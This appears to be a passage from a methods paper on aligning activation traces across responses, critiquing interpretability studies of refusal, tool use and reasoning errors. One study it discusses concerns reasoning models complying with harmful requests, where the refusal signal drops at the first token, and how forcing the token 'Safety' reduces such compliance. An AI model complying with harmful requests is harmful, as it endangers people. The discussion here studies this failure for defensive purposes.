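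For the longest movements (220 steps), DTW raised the average score across 12 models by 34%, from 0.065 to 0.087. The correlation between the score and the models' success rates barely changed, from 0.617 to 0.610, because DTW raised every model's score by a similar percentage, and multiplying all the scores by the same factor leaves a correlation unchanged. The choice of alignment therefore affects the size of the score but not the conclusion that higher-scoring models succeed more often. All the movements in a comparison had the same number of steps, so the result provides little evidence about traces of different lengths.

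Similar results under several schemes can also mean that the outcome hardly depends on alignment. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a robot-control model's activations during one task and inserted them while it attempted another. They chose which recorded step to insert at each moment by step number, by DTW on the arm's path, or by the phase of the gripper's movement. They then measured how often the robot followed the movements of the recorded task.

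| Matching of steps | First model | Three further versions of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Step number | 100% | 98–100% |
| DTW | 94% | 67–69% |
| Gripper phase | 83% | not reported |
| Recorded steps in shuffled order | 87% | 70–72% |
| No insertion | 0% | 2–6% |

With the first model, all three alignments scored far above the 0% floor, so the inserted activations clearly influenced the robot. But shuffling the steps worked about as well as aligning them by gripper phase. The result supports the claim that the activations carry the recorded task, but gives no reason to think any of the alignments is correct.

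The similarity between DTW and step-number alignment in the first model is also less informative than it looks, because DTW matched every step to the step with the same number for five of the nine task pairs, making the two schemes identical. In the three further versions, DTW changed about 70% of the inserted steps and did no better than shuffling.

In other cases, a small change in alignment alters the conclusion. In *Comparing Trajectories from Positions Alone*, Daum, De Martini and colleagues (2026) evaluated two methods that estimate a robot's position, one based mainly on laser scans and the other on the robot's leg movements. They shifted the estimates by up to 0.4 seconds in either direction before comparing them with a reference path. The laser method was generally more accurate, but the leg-based method did better when the shift was large enough in one direction.

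The recordings supposedly shared a synchronized clock, so the correct shift should have been zero, but two ways of estimating it for the laser method both gave about −0.1 seconds. Leaving that offset uncorrected raised the error from 1.86 to 3.06 centimetres, or 65%. The leg-based estimates needed almost no shift, so applying the same correction to both methods would have put one of them at a disadvantage. The demonstration shows that rankings can change, but it covers only one recording and two methods, which is too few to estimate how often they do.

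Activation traces can be offset from each other, for example if two features come from code that numbers the rows differently. If a researcher claims that a deception score rises three tokens before a refusal score, they can shift one of the traces by a token or two in each direction to see how much the claim depends on the exact numbering.

### Choosing and reporting the schemes

Researchers should list the schemes to compare before seeing any results. A scheme belongs on the list if its assumption about timing is plausible for the claim and the data allow it. Truncated responses, for example, rule out counting from the end. In one part of the data for *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), a 1,024-token limit contributed to 83% of one model's answers stopping mid-sentence, compared with 2% of another's.

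That study is also a good example of planned comparisons. It tested whether a classifier could identify which system wrote an answer, and ran every test on the full text, on the first 800 characters, and with truncated answers excluded. Cutting the text to 800 characters removes almost all information about where an answer stops. For activation traces, researchers could run each alignment on all responses, on the first 100 tokens, and on completed responses only.

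For a claim about when a refusal begins to form, a reasonable set of alignment schemes might include counting from the start, anchoring to the first word of the refusal, and applying one fitted shift. Including five nearly identical versions of DTW would make the result look more robust than it is. It also helps to write down what each scheme should produce if the claim is true. If preparation for the refusal begins a fixed number of tokens before its first word, anchoring should give a sharp rise and counting from the start a blurred one, so the blurred rise would not count against the claim.

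The statistic, features, responses and treatment of missing values have to stay the same across schemes. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) shows how the effect of an overlooked scoring rule can be mistaken for an effect of position. Its probe, which read at most 384 tokens, predicted which of two replies people preferred. The probe's accuracy seemed to rise from 56.5% to 60.6% when it kept the end of the text instead of the start.

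When the probe kept the start, however, it read two identical texts in 649 of the 8,000 test pairs, mostly because the replies differed only after the limit. The probe gave these pairs a score of zero, which the scoring rule counted as an error. Giving them half credit, as for a coin toss, raised the accuracy to 60.6% without changing which part of the text the probe read. The apparent advantage of keeping the end therefore came from how the rule treated ties.

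Fitted schemes match traces more closely than fixed rules do, even on noise. Researchers should therefore run every scheme on the same null traces and report how far each scheme's result on real traces exceeds its result on the null traces, if possible on a held-out feature.

All the planned results belong in the report, including those that contradict the claim. For each scheme, a table could give the effect size, the typical null value, the p-value and the number of contributing responses at the position of interest. Effect sizes matter because two schemes may give p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 for practically the same effect. Gjølbye and colleagues similarly recommend reporting raw and length-corrected values side by side.

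Reporting only the best result makes false positives more likely. With five independent schemes and a threshold of 0.05, the chance that at least one gives a significant result on pure noise is 23%. Alignment schemes usually give correlated results, so the actual chance is lower, but still above 5%.

The same problem arises with any setting that researchers choose after seeing the data. Xie and colleagues also tested their score on five policies controlling real robots. In their main result, which used movements of 110 steps, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with success (p = 0.04). With the 7-step length they had specified beforehand, the correlation was 0.43 (p = 0.24). They disclose both figures and call the longer setting exploratory. If they had picked the best of the ten lengths they tried on other models, a simple correction would multiply the p-value by ten, to about 0.4.

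Multiplying by the number of schemes is always safe but often too strict. A better correction uses the null datasets:

1. Run every scheme on the real data and on each of 999 null datasets.
2. For each scheme, rank all 1,000 results to give each dataset a p-value.
3. Keep the smallest p-value in each dataset.
4. Count how many null datasets have a smallest p-value at least as low as the real one.

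Suppose the best of five schemes gives p = 0.012, and 38 of 999 null datasets contain a p-value that low or lower. The corrected value is (1 + 38)/1,000 = 0.039, whereas multiplying by five would give 0.06. Converting each result to a p-value before choosing the best keeps DTW from being selected merely because its correlations are higher. The correction reflects how strongly the schemes' results are related only if every scheme is applied to each null dataset.

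Researchers don't need a correction for a main scheme they named in advance, or for a claim that the effect appears under every scheme on the list. The second claim requires the largest p-value to be below the threshold, which is less likely to happen by chance than just one p-value falling below it.

### When schemes agree

Agreement across alignment schemes is weak evidence for a conclusion if the schemes match nearly the same tokens. For responses of 190 and 210 tokens, counting from the start matches token 100 of the shorter response to token 100 of the longer one, counting from the end matches it to token 120, and relative position matches it to about token 111. A rise in activation that takes 60 tokens will look similar under all three schemes. Researchers can report how far apart the schemes place the same token, and repeat the comparison on the responses whose lengths differ most.

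Schemes can also agree because they share a bias. Any fitted scheme can reproduce its template from noise, so adding more fitted schemes does not make a spike in the average more credible. Fixed schemes can share a weakness too. In the recordings of lever-pressing rats, three alignments to the animals' behaviour all hid the same rhythm. An anchor chosen from the signal itself will produce a rise whether researchers measure time in tokens or sentences.

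The bias may be unrelated to alignment. He et al. trained probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether its final answer would be correct. The table gives the probes' average area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) on four models.

| Problems | Comparing answers to different questions | Comparing answers to the same question |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Competition maths | 0.66 | 0.51 |
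| Logical deduction | 0.72 | 0.52 |

Much of the probes' apparent success therefore came from differences between questions, such as their difficulty. If a probe score reflects difficulty from the first token to the last, correct and incorrect answers will differ under every alignment scheme, so agreement across schemes is not evidence about the course of the reasoning. Comparing several answers to the same question, as He and colleagues do, removes this bias, which would remain under any other warp.

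Several checks can also support the same wrong explanation. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examined a method for finding attention heads, small components of a language model, that appear to produce unfair answers. Unfair answers averaged 25 tokens and fair ones 49, so the method might have picked heads that track length. Length alone separated the two kinds of answer well, with an area under the curve of 0.835, and other correlational checks also supported the length explanation. A later test in the same study rejected it. The earlier checks had looked for an association with length, which could exist whether or not length was responsible.

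Comparing alignment schemes is more informative when they are likely to fail for different reasons. Counting from the start cannot fit noise, but it is vulnerable to dropout and assumes that every response starts the process at the same token. A fitted shift avoids that assumption but can fit noise. If both schemes give similar results on responses of matched length, and the fitted shift also passes on a held-out feature, dropout and fitted noise are both unlikely explanations for the result.

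### When schemes disagree

Disagreement between alignment schemes can show what a signal is locked to, meaning the event or position from which its timing varies least. Suppose a probe score has a brief bump, with a width (standard deviation) of 5 tokens, centered 20 tokens before the final answer, and the answer's position varies between responses with a standard deviation of 40 tokens. Averaging the traces preserves the bump if they are aligned to the answer, but reduces its height to 5/√(5² + 40²), or 12% of the original, if they are aligned to the start.

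If researchers can locate the event separately in each response, they can compare the fixed schemes with one regression of its position on the response's length:

position = intercept + slope × length

| Event in responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens | Slope | Intercept | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 40 | Fixed distance from the start |
| Tokens 80, 180, 280 | 1 | −20 | Fixed distance from the end |
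| Tokens 40, 80, 120 | 0.4 | 0 | Fixed relative position |
| Tokens 70, 120, 170 | 0.5 | 20 | Halfway through what follows a 40-token opening |

None of the three fixed schemes would align the events in the last row. The regression identifies this pattern, but a reader comparing the three blurred averages might conclude only that the signal is weak.

Noise can make the regression misleading. If researchers define the event as the largest value in each trace, then in pure noise it is equally likely to fall anywhere, so its average position is the middle. The slope is then 0.5 and the intercept is almost zero, as if the event were locked to relative position. A real event at a fixed relative position should scatter much less around the line than noise does. For noise, the standard deviation of the scatter is 29% of the response's length, or 87 tokens in a response of 300.

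A difference between groups can also depend on the alignment scheme. Suppose the score in every response rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.6 over the first 50 tokens and then stays there. Correct answers have 100 tokens and incorrect ones have 300. A quarter of the way through, a correct answer is at token 25 with a score of 0.4, while an incorrect answer is at token 75 with a score of 0.6. Aligning by relative position therefore produces a gap of 0.2 between the groups at that point, while aligning by token count from the start produces none.

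Counting from the start is not always the safer choice. If the score followed relative position, counting from the start would be the scheme that created the gap. Researchers can settle this by running the regression separately on correct and incorrect answers, so that differences between the two groups cannot affect it, provided lengths vary enough within each group.

Disagreement sometimes reveals a problem with the measure. Grant and colleagues also asked whether the robot's path after an insertion was closer, by DTW, to the recorded task or to the task it had been told to do. On one set of short tasks, the recorded task was closer in 91% of episodes by DTW and in 99% when they compared the direction of movement at each step. On long tasks, with only 24 episodes, the figures were 46% and 96%. They attribute the gap to length, since the insertion often cut an episode short and a short path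 can look closer to whichever reference path is shorter. Rerunning DTW with the episode and both reference paths cut to the same number of steps would test this explanation.

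## What the checks in published language-model studies establish

Studies of activation traces usually test whether a feature affects what the model does. They less often test whether the alignment produced the timing they report. Removing a feature may change the model's behaviour even if the pattern in its aligned average comes from response lengths or the words at the anchor.

Five studies from 2026 show the difference. Three appeared in earlier sections. The fourth, *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), examines why reasoning models comply with harmful requests that ordinary models refuse. The fifth, *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), examines whether a model decides to use a tool, such as a search engine, before or after it reasons about the choice.

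| Study | Models | Data | Alignment | Reported finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* | Llama-3.3-70B | 146 responses with a correction, 50 without | Start of the correction | Certain latents fire at 4.4 times baseline before it and 2.1 times after |
| Yang and colleagues | Three reasoning models, each paired with an ordinary one | 100 harmful prompts per pair | First generated token | The gap in refusal signal widens by 189%, 20% and 100% |
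| *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* | Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 472 maths problems, 12,032 multiple-choice questions | Relative position | Correct and incorrect answers differ most near the end, in Qwen3 only |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, with GPT-OSS-20B in an appendix | A benchmark of 3,652 questions and a second benchmark | Percentage of the reasoning | Tool use is predictable before the reasoning starts, less so 5% of the way in |
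| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Seven reasoning models | Six evaluation datasets | Percentage of the prompt, then of the reasoning | The first 5% of the reasoning is nearly enough to predict maths errors |

Unless attributed to a paper, the alternative explanations and further checks proposed here are inferences from the published numbers.

All five studies take their reference points from the text or its format, such as a restart phrase or the marker that ends the reasoning. This avoids the false ramp that averaging produces before a threshold crossing. But a text anchor puts similar words at time zero in every response, so any feature that responds to those words will peak there. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also record one event from the activations, the first token where the probe score passes 0.8. They give its position to a classifier and do not average traces around it, so the false ramp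 does not arise.

### Anchoring to a correction

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, researchers pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic by boosting an unrelated sparse-autoencoder latent at every token. Occasionally the model wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. They used another language model, Claude, to mark where each correction began, numbered that position zero, and averaged 26 latents in bins of about six tokens. Mean activation was 0.0119 in the off-topic part and 0.0058 after the correction. It was 0.0027 in 50 responses that answered properly on the first attempt.

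Some of this difference is to be expected from how the researchers chose the latents. They looked for latents that behaved differently when a response was paired with its own prompt than with a different one. Such latents respond to whether the text fits the question, and the anchor is the point where the text starts to fit it again. The average could therefore fall at time zero even if the latents played no part in detecting the error.

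The average also doesn't show how few latents are responsible for the fall. In the paper's list of each latent's activation in the off-topic and on-topic parts, two of the 26 account for 56% of the difference between the means. Their automatic labels concern definitions of technical terms and document formatting. The paper describes such labels as unreliable, but a separate curve for each latent would show whether the pattern is general.

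Most of the study's controls tested whether the latents affect successful corrections. Setting all 26 latents to zero lowered the rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8% of responses, while zeroing random latents with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%. On 20 new prompts, zeroing the 26 latents lowered the rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from about 12 responses to 9, which is too few to show much. None of these results is evidence about when the latents activate.

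Another control helps with interpreting the timing. The researchers gave an unsteered model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of an off-topic response and let it continue. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same prompts. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a correction. A change in the latents before the restart phrase does not necessarily mean that the model was monitoring its internal state, and the paper does not claim that it does.

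A second group of latents, selected by searching their labels for words such as "apologize" and "mistake", rose as the correction approached and peaked just after it began. The peak is almost guaranteed, because the anchor is where the model starts writing such words. The earlier rise is more interesting, but six-token bins and a smooth curve drawn through them can make a jump at token 0 look as though it began several tokens sooner. Plotting each of the last 20 tokens before the anchor separately would show whether the rise starts before the correction.

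The easiest check that could overturn the main interpretation uses steered responses that went off topic and stayed there. There should be many of these, since about 4,500 of the 4,877 steered responses in the main experiment contained no restart and first attempts averaged only 26 out of 100. Researchers could assign each one the correction position from a corrected response and record the same latents. If activation before that position also averages about 0.012, the latents track off-topic text in general, and the 4.4-fold difference is not specific to correction.

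### Counting from the first generated token

Every response has a first token, so an average at that position includes all responses and is unaffected by their lengths. The main risk is that models start their responses with different words.

Yang and colleagues measured a refusal signal by projecting hidden states on a refusal direction at each layer and averaging over layers. They took the directions from an ordinary model and applied them to a reasoning model from the same family. The two models had fairly similar signals while processing harmful prompts. At the first generated token, the signal stayed strong in the ordinary model but dropped in the reasoning model.

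To summarize this, they defined

R = (G₀ − G₋₁) / M

where G is the ordinary model's signal minus the reasoning model's, at the first generated token (0) or the last prompt token (−1), and M is the average absolute size of the four signals involved. The values were 189% for the Llama pair with 8 billion parameters, 20% for the Qwen pair with 7 billion and 100% for the Qwen pair with 14 billion. The 95% confidence intervals were narrow, at 180% to 200% for the largest.

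R measures how much the gap widens, not how far the reasoning model falls. Suppose both signals are 1 at the last prompt token. If the ordinary model's signal stays at 1 and the reasoning model's drops to 0, then G rises from 0 to 1, M is 0.75 and R is 133%. R is also 133% if the reasoning model's signal stays at 1 and the ordinary model's rises to 3, because G then rises from 0 to 2 and M is 1.5. The plotted signals do show a drop in the reasoning models, but the confidence intervals do not describe it. Reporting each model's change separately would describe that drop.

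Yang and colleagues also plot harmless prompts. On these, the signal dropped noticeably in the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model but stayed comparatively stable in the 7-billion-parameter one. They conclude that the drop also occurs on harmless prompts, but less consistently. The 8-billion-parameter model belongs to the pair with the largest R, so an unknown part of the 189% is unrelated to harm. Subtracting the R for harmless prompts would give the part that is related to harm.

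The drop may also come from the first word of the response. The reasoning models began the vast majority of responses with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse. The ordinary models often began refusals with "I", as in "I'm sorry". The state at the first generated token reflects that token, so the comparison at token 0 is partly between "Okay" and "I". This is more of a concern because the researchers derived the refusal directions from the contributions of attention heads they had selected for their effect on whether the model would say "I" or "Sure".

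Researchers could force the ordinary model to begin with "Okay" and measure its refusal signal at that token, which would take minutes for 100 prompts. If the signal falls as far as it does in the reasoning model, the word explains the collapse. If it stays high, the models differ in a way that the word does not explain.

The study has better evidence that the first token affects behaviour. Forcing the reasoning models to start with "Safety" cut the share of harmful responses on one benchmark from 49% to 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37% to 4% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Adding the refusal directions only at the first token cut the shares to 15% and 7%. These results support intervening at the first token, but they do not show that the natural drop in the signal determines whether a response is harmful, since responses that end in refusal also start with "Okay". Comparing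 the size of the drop between responses that end in refusal and those that end in compliance would test that link without generating new responses.

### Relative position

Plotting responses by percentage of their length can mislead when lengths differ between groups. The same percentage may fall at different stages of the response, such as the answer in one group and the reasoning in the other. It can also reveal the full length of a response to a classifier that is supposed to use only the beginning.

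#### Heatmaps of correct and incorrect answers

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* measured how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next at each layer, and from one layer to the next at each token. It stretched every response to a common length by linear interpolation, then subtracted the average for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, correct answers showed larger movements, mostly near the end of the response. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, the differences were small throughout.

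Aligning responses by relative position is also most likely to match different stages near the end. Suppose the final answer takes 300 tokens. It begins at 90% of a 3,000-token response and at 98% of a 15,000-token response. If correct responses tend to be the short ones, then between 90% and 98% the heatmap compares final-answer tokens from correct responses with reasoning tokens from incorrect ones.

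The token limit could have the same effect. Generation stopped at 16,384 tokens, and a response cut off before it gives an answer presumably counts as incorrect, so the right edge of the heatmap may compare interrupted reasoning with finished answers. The easiest missing check is to remove the responses that reached the limit and redraw the heatmap. Aligning the remaining responses at the marker that ends the reasoning would then test whether the difference comes from writing the answer.

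The study's own checks cover a summary score that averages the movements over the whole response, giving more weight to the layers that change most. The table gives the score's AUROC (area under the ROC curve) for predicting correct answers on 500 competition maths problems.

| Part of the response scored | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| First 50% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
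| First 75% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning only | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Answer only | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Whole response | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The summary score predicts almost as well without the last quarter of the response, and it predicts better from the reasoning than from the answer. This is evidence against the idea that the score merely detects answer-writing. It also fits poorly with the heatmaps, where the difference is concentrated near the end. The two results do not contradict each other, because the heatmaps come from a smaller model and use unweighted movements, but the results from the other models do not support the late difference.

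Response length is a strong alternative to the summary score as a predictor of correctness. In Qwen3-4B, the number of tokens alone reached 0.71 on the same problems, with shorter responses more often correct. The researchers therefore divided that model's responses into groups of similar length and found that the score still predicted correctness within them. This is good evidence for the score but not for the heatmaps, which they did not divide by length.

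The same study also shows why it matters to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. When the researchers gave Qwen3-4B part of a worked solution, the average score fell, and when they gave it the whole solution, the average returned almost to its original level. Within the correct answers and within the incorrect answers, however, the average kept falling. The overall average recovered only because more answers were correct, and correct answers score higher.

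#### Decisions about using a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of nine positions, including the last token before the reasoning, several points set as percentages of the reasoning's length, and its final token. Before the model had written any reasoning, the best probes predicted whether it would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.90 in both main models and on both benchmarks. Accuracy dipped at about the 5% point and returned to nearly 1 by the end of the reasoning.

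The result measured before the reasoning starts does not depend on the percentages, because every response has that position. However, the prompt itself may reveal the decision. Each prompt lists the available tools, and that list may be empty or contain nothing suitable. A probe could predict the decision by recognizing such prompts, even if the model has not yet decided. The easiest check is to train a classifier on the prompt text alone. If it also reaches 0.90, the probe's accuracy is not evidence of an early decision.

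The researchers tested whether the direction they found affects the decision by adding it to the activations, or subtracting it, in 100 held-out examples for each condition. At the strongest setting, this changed the decision in 11% to 79% of examples when the models reasoned first. A direction from an unrelated task changed none, so the effect was not just general disruption. Because they applied the direction both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, the experiment shows that the direction influences the decision, but not whether it does so before the reasoning starts. Steering only up to the first reasoning token would show that.

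The study suggests that the dip at 5% reflects uncertainty that reasoning introduces. A simpler explanation is that each probe reads only one token. The last token before the reasoning is normally the same piece of formatting in every response, whereas the token at 5% could be any word. Averaging the hidden states of the ten tokens around that point would remove much of the noise from individual words. If the dip then disappeared, that would mean it didn't reflect a change in the decision.

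The recovery after the dip could partly reflect the length of the reasoning. In the steering experiment, GLM-Z1-9B averaged about 720 tokens of reasoning on the main benchmark when it called a tool and 320 when it did not. Halfway through, the first group is at token 360 on average and the second at token 160, so a probe that detected only how many tokens the model had written would separate them fairly well. On the second benchmark, the reasoning was shorter when the model called a tool, averaging 470 tokens compared with 714 otherwise, so a probe could use length there too. The averages for Qwen3-4B were much closer. Researchers can measure the problem directly by predicting the decision from the token number at each percentage of the reasoning, which requires no activations.

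#### Probe scores during reasoning

Chrabąszcz and colleagues used classifiers based on features of how a probe score changes, such as its slope, variance and number of peaks. They cut the traces off at different percentages to see how much of the reasoning the classifiers needed. The classifiers predicted maths errors almost as well as they ever did from the first 5% of the reasoning, while their predictions of harmful responses improved gradually as they received more. The researchers took this to mean that instability in incorrect mathematical reasoning appears almost at once.

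An appendix repeats the analysis with cuts at a fixed number of tokens, and the order reverses. Prediction of harmful responses stopped improving after roughly 1,000 tokens, while prediction of maths errors was still improving at 4,000. The paper's explanation is that maths traces vary sixfold in length, so a fixed number of tokens covers a very different fraction of each.

That explanation seems incomplete. A cut at 4,000 tokens includes the first 5% of any trace shorter than 80,000 tokens. If the first 5% contained nearly all the useful information, a classifier given the first 4,000 tokens should already be near its best.

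Cutting each trace at a fixed percentage may instead reveal how long the whole response is. The first 5% of a 2,000-token trace is 100 tokens, and the first 5% of a 12,000-token trace is 600, so a classifier that can distinguish these segment lengths can infer something about the length of the full response. Several of the features could make this possible, because a longer segment has room for more peaks, and the same rise spread over more tokens gives a smaller slope per token.

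Response length would help a classifier here. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, token count alone predicted whether answers to school maths problems were correct, with an AUROC of 0.83 in both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used the same two models and problem set. A fixed cut reveals the length only of responses that end before it, so the classifier's accuracy should keep rising as the cut moves later, and it did.

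Other explanations are possible. For example, a fixed cut mixes finished and unfinished responses, and one classifier may handle that mixture badly. The easiest further check is to predict maths errors using only the number of tokens in the 5% segment. If that works nearly as well as using the full set of features, the claim that errors show up early in the probe scores loses its main support. The result for harmful responses is less open to this objection because it does not rely on a short opening segment.

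Comparing the two axes was a valuable check, and publishing the comparison exposed the problem. A reader who saw only the percentages would conclude that a monitor could catch maths errors almost immediately. Live monitors cannot use relative position, so only the curve by token count applies to them.

### Fitted warps

A limited search found no study that fits a time warp to language-model activations and tests it on held-out features or null traces. Harrasse and colleagues refitted a model to reasoning with shuffled sentences, and Gjølbye and colleagues corrected a summary of each response for length. Neither study matched tokens across responses.

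The closest example is Hsu and colleagues' comparison of spoken and written questions. They fitted the DTW matching at one layer and kept it fixed while comparing other pairs of layers. For each speech layer, they found the most similar text layer.

The researchers reused the matching at other layers to learn which layers correspond. Although this resembles a test on held-out features, they did not measure whether the matching lined up those features better than a simple rule would. Even if they had, success would be weak evidence for the matching, because neighbouring layers share so much content.

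They tested how sensitive their result was to the settings of dynamic time warping (DTW). Using Qwen2.5-Omni and 100 items from each benchmark, they fitted the matching at layers 0, 5, 10 and 20, tried two distance measures, and ran DTW with and without a band of width 64. Such a test can reveal that a conclusion depends on one arbitrary setting, but it can't reveal an error common to all the settings, because every version uses DTW to match the same recordings to the same texts.

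An easy null test reruns DTW after pairing each recording with the text of a different question of similar length. If the same layers still correspond, their correspondence does not depend on matching the right words.

Xie and colleagues tested more thoroughly whether a result came from warping, though they warped robot arm movements rather than activations. At ten movement lengths, from 7 to 220 steps, using dynamic time warping (DTW) changed their score's correlation with task success by between −3.2% and +0.6%. Their conclusion did not require the warp to match the right moments, and this test does not show that it did.
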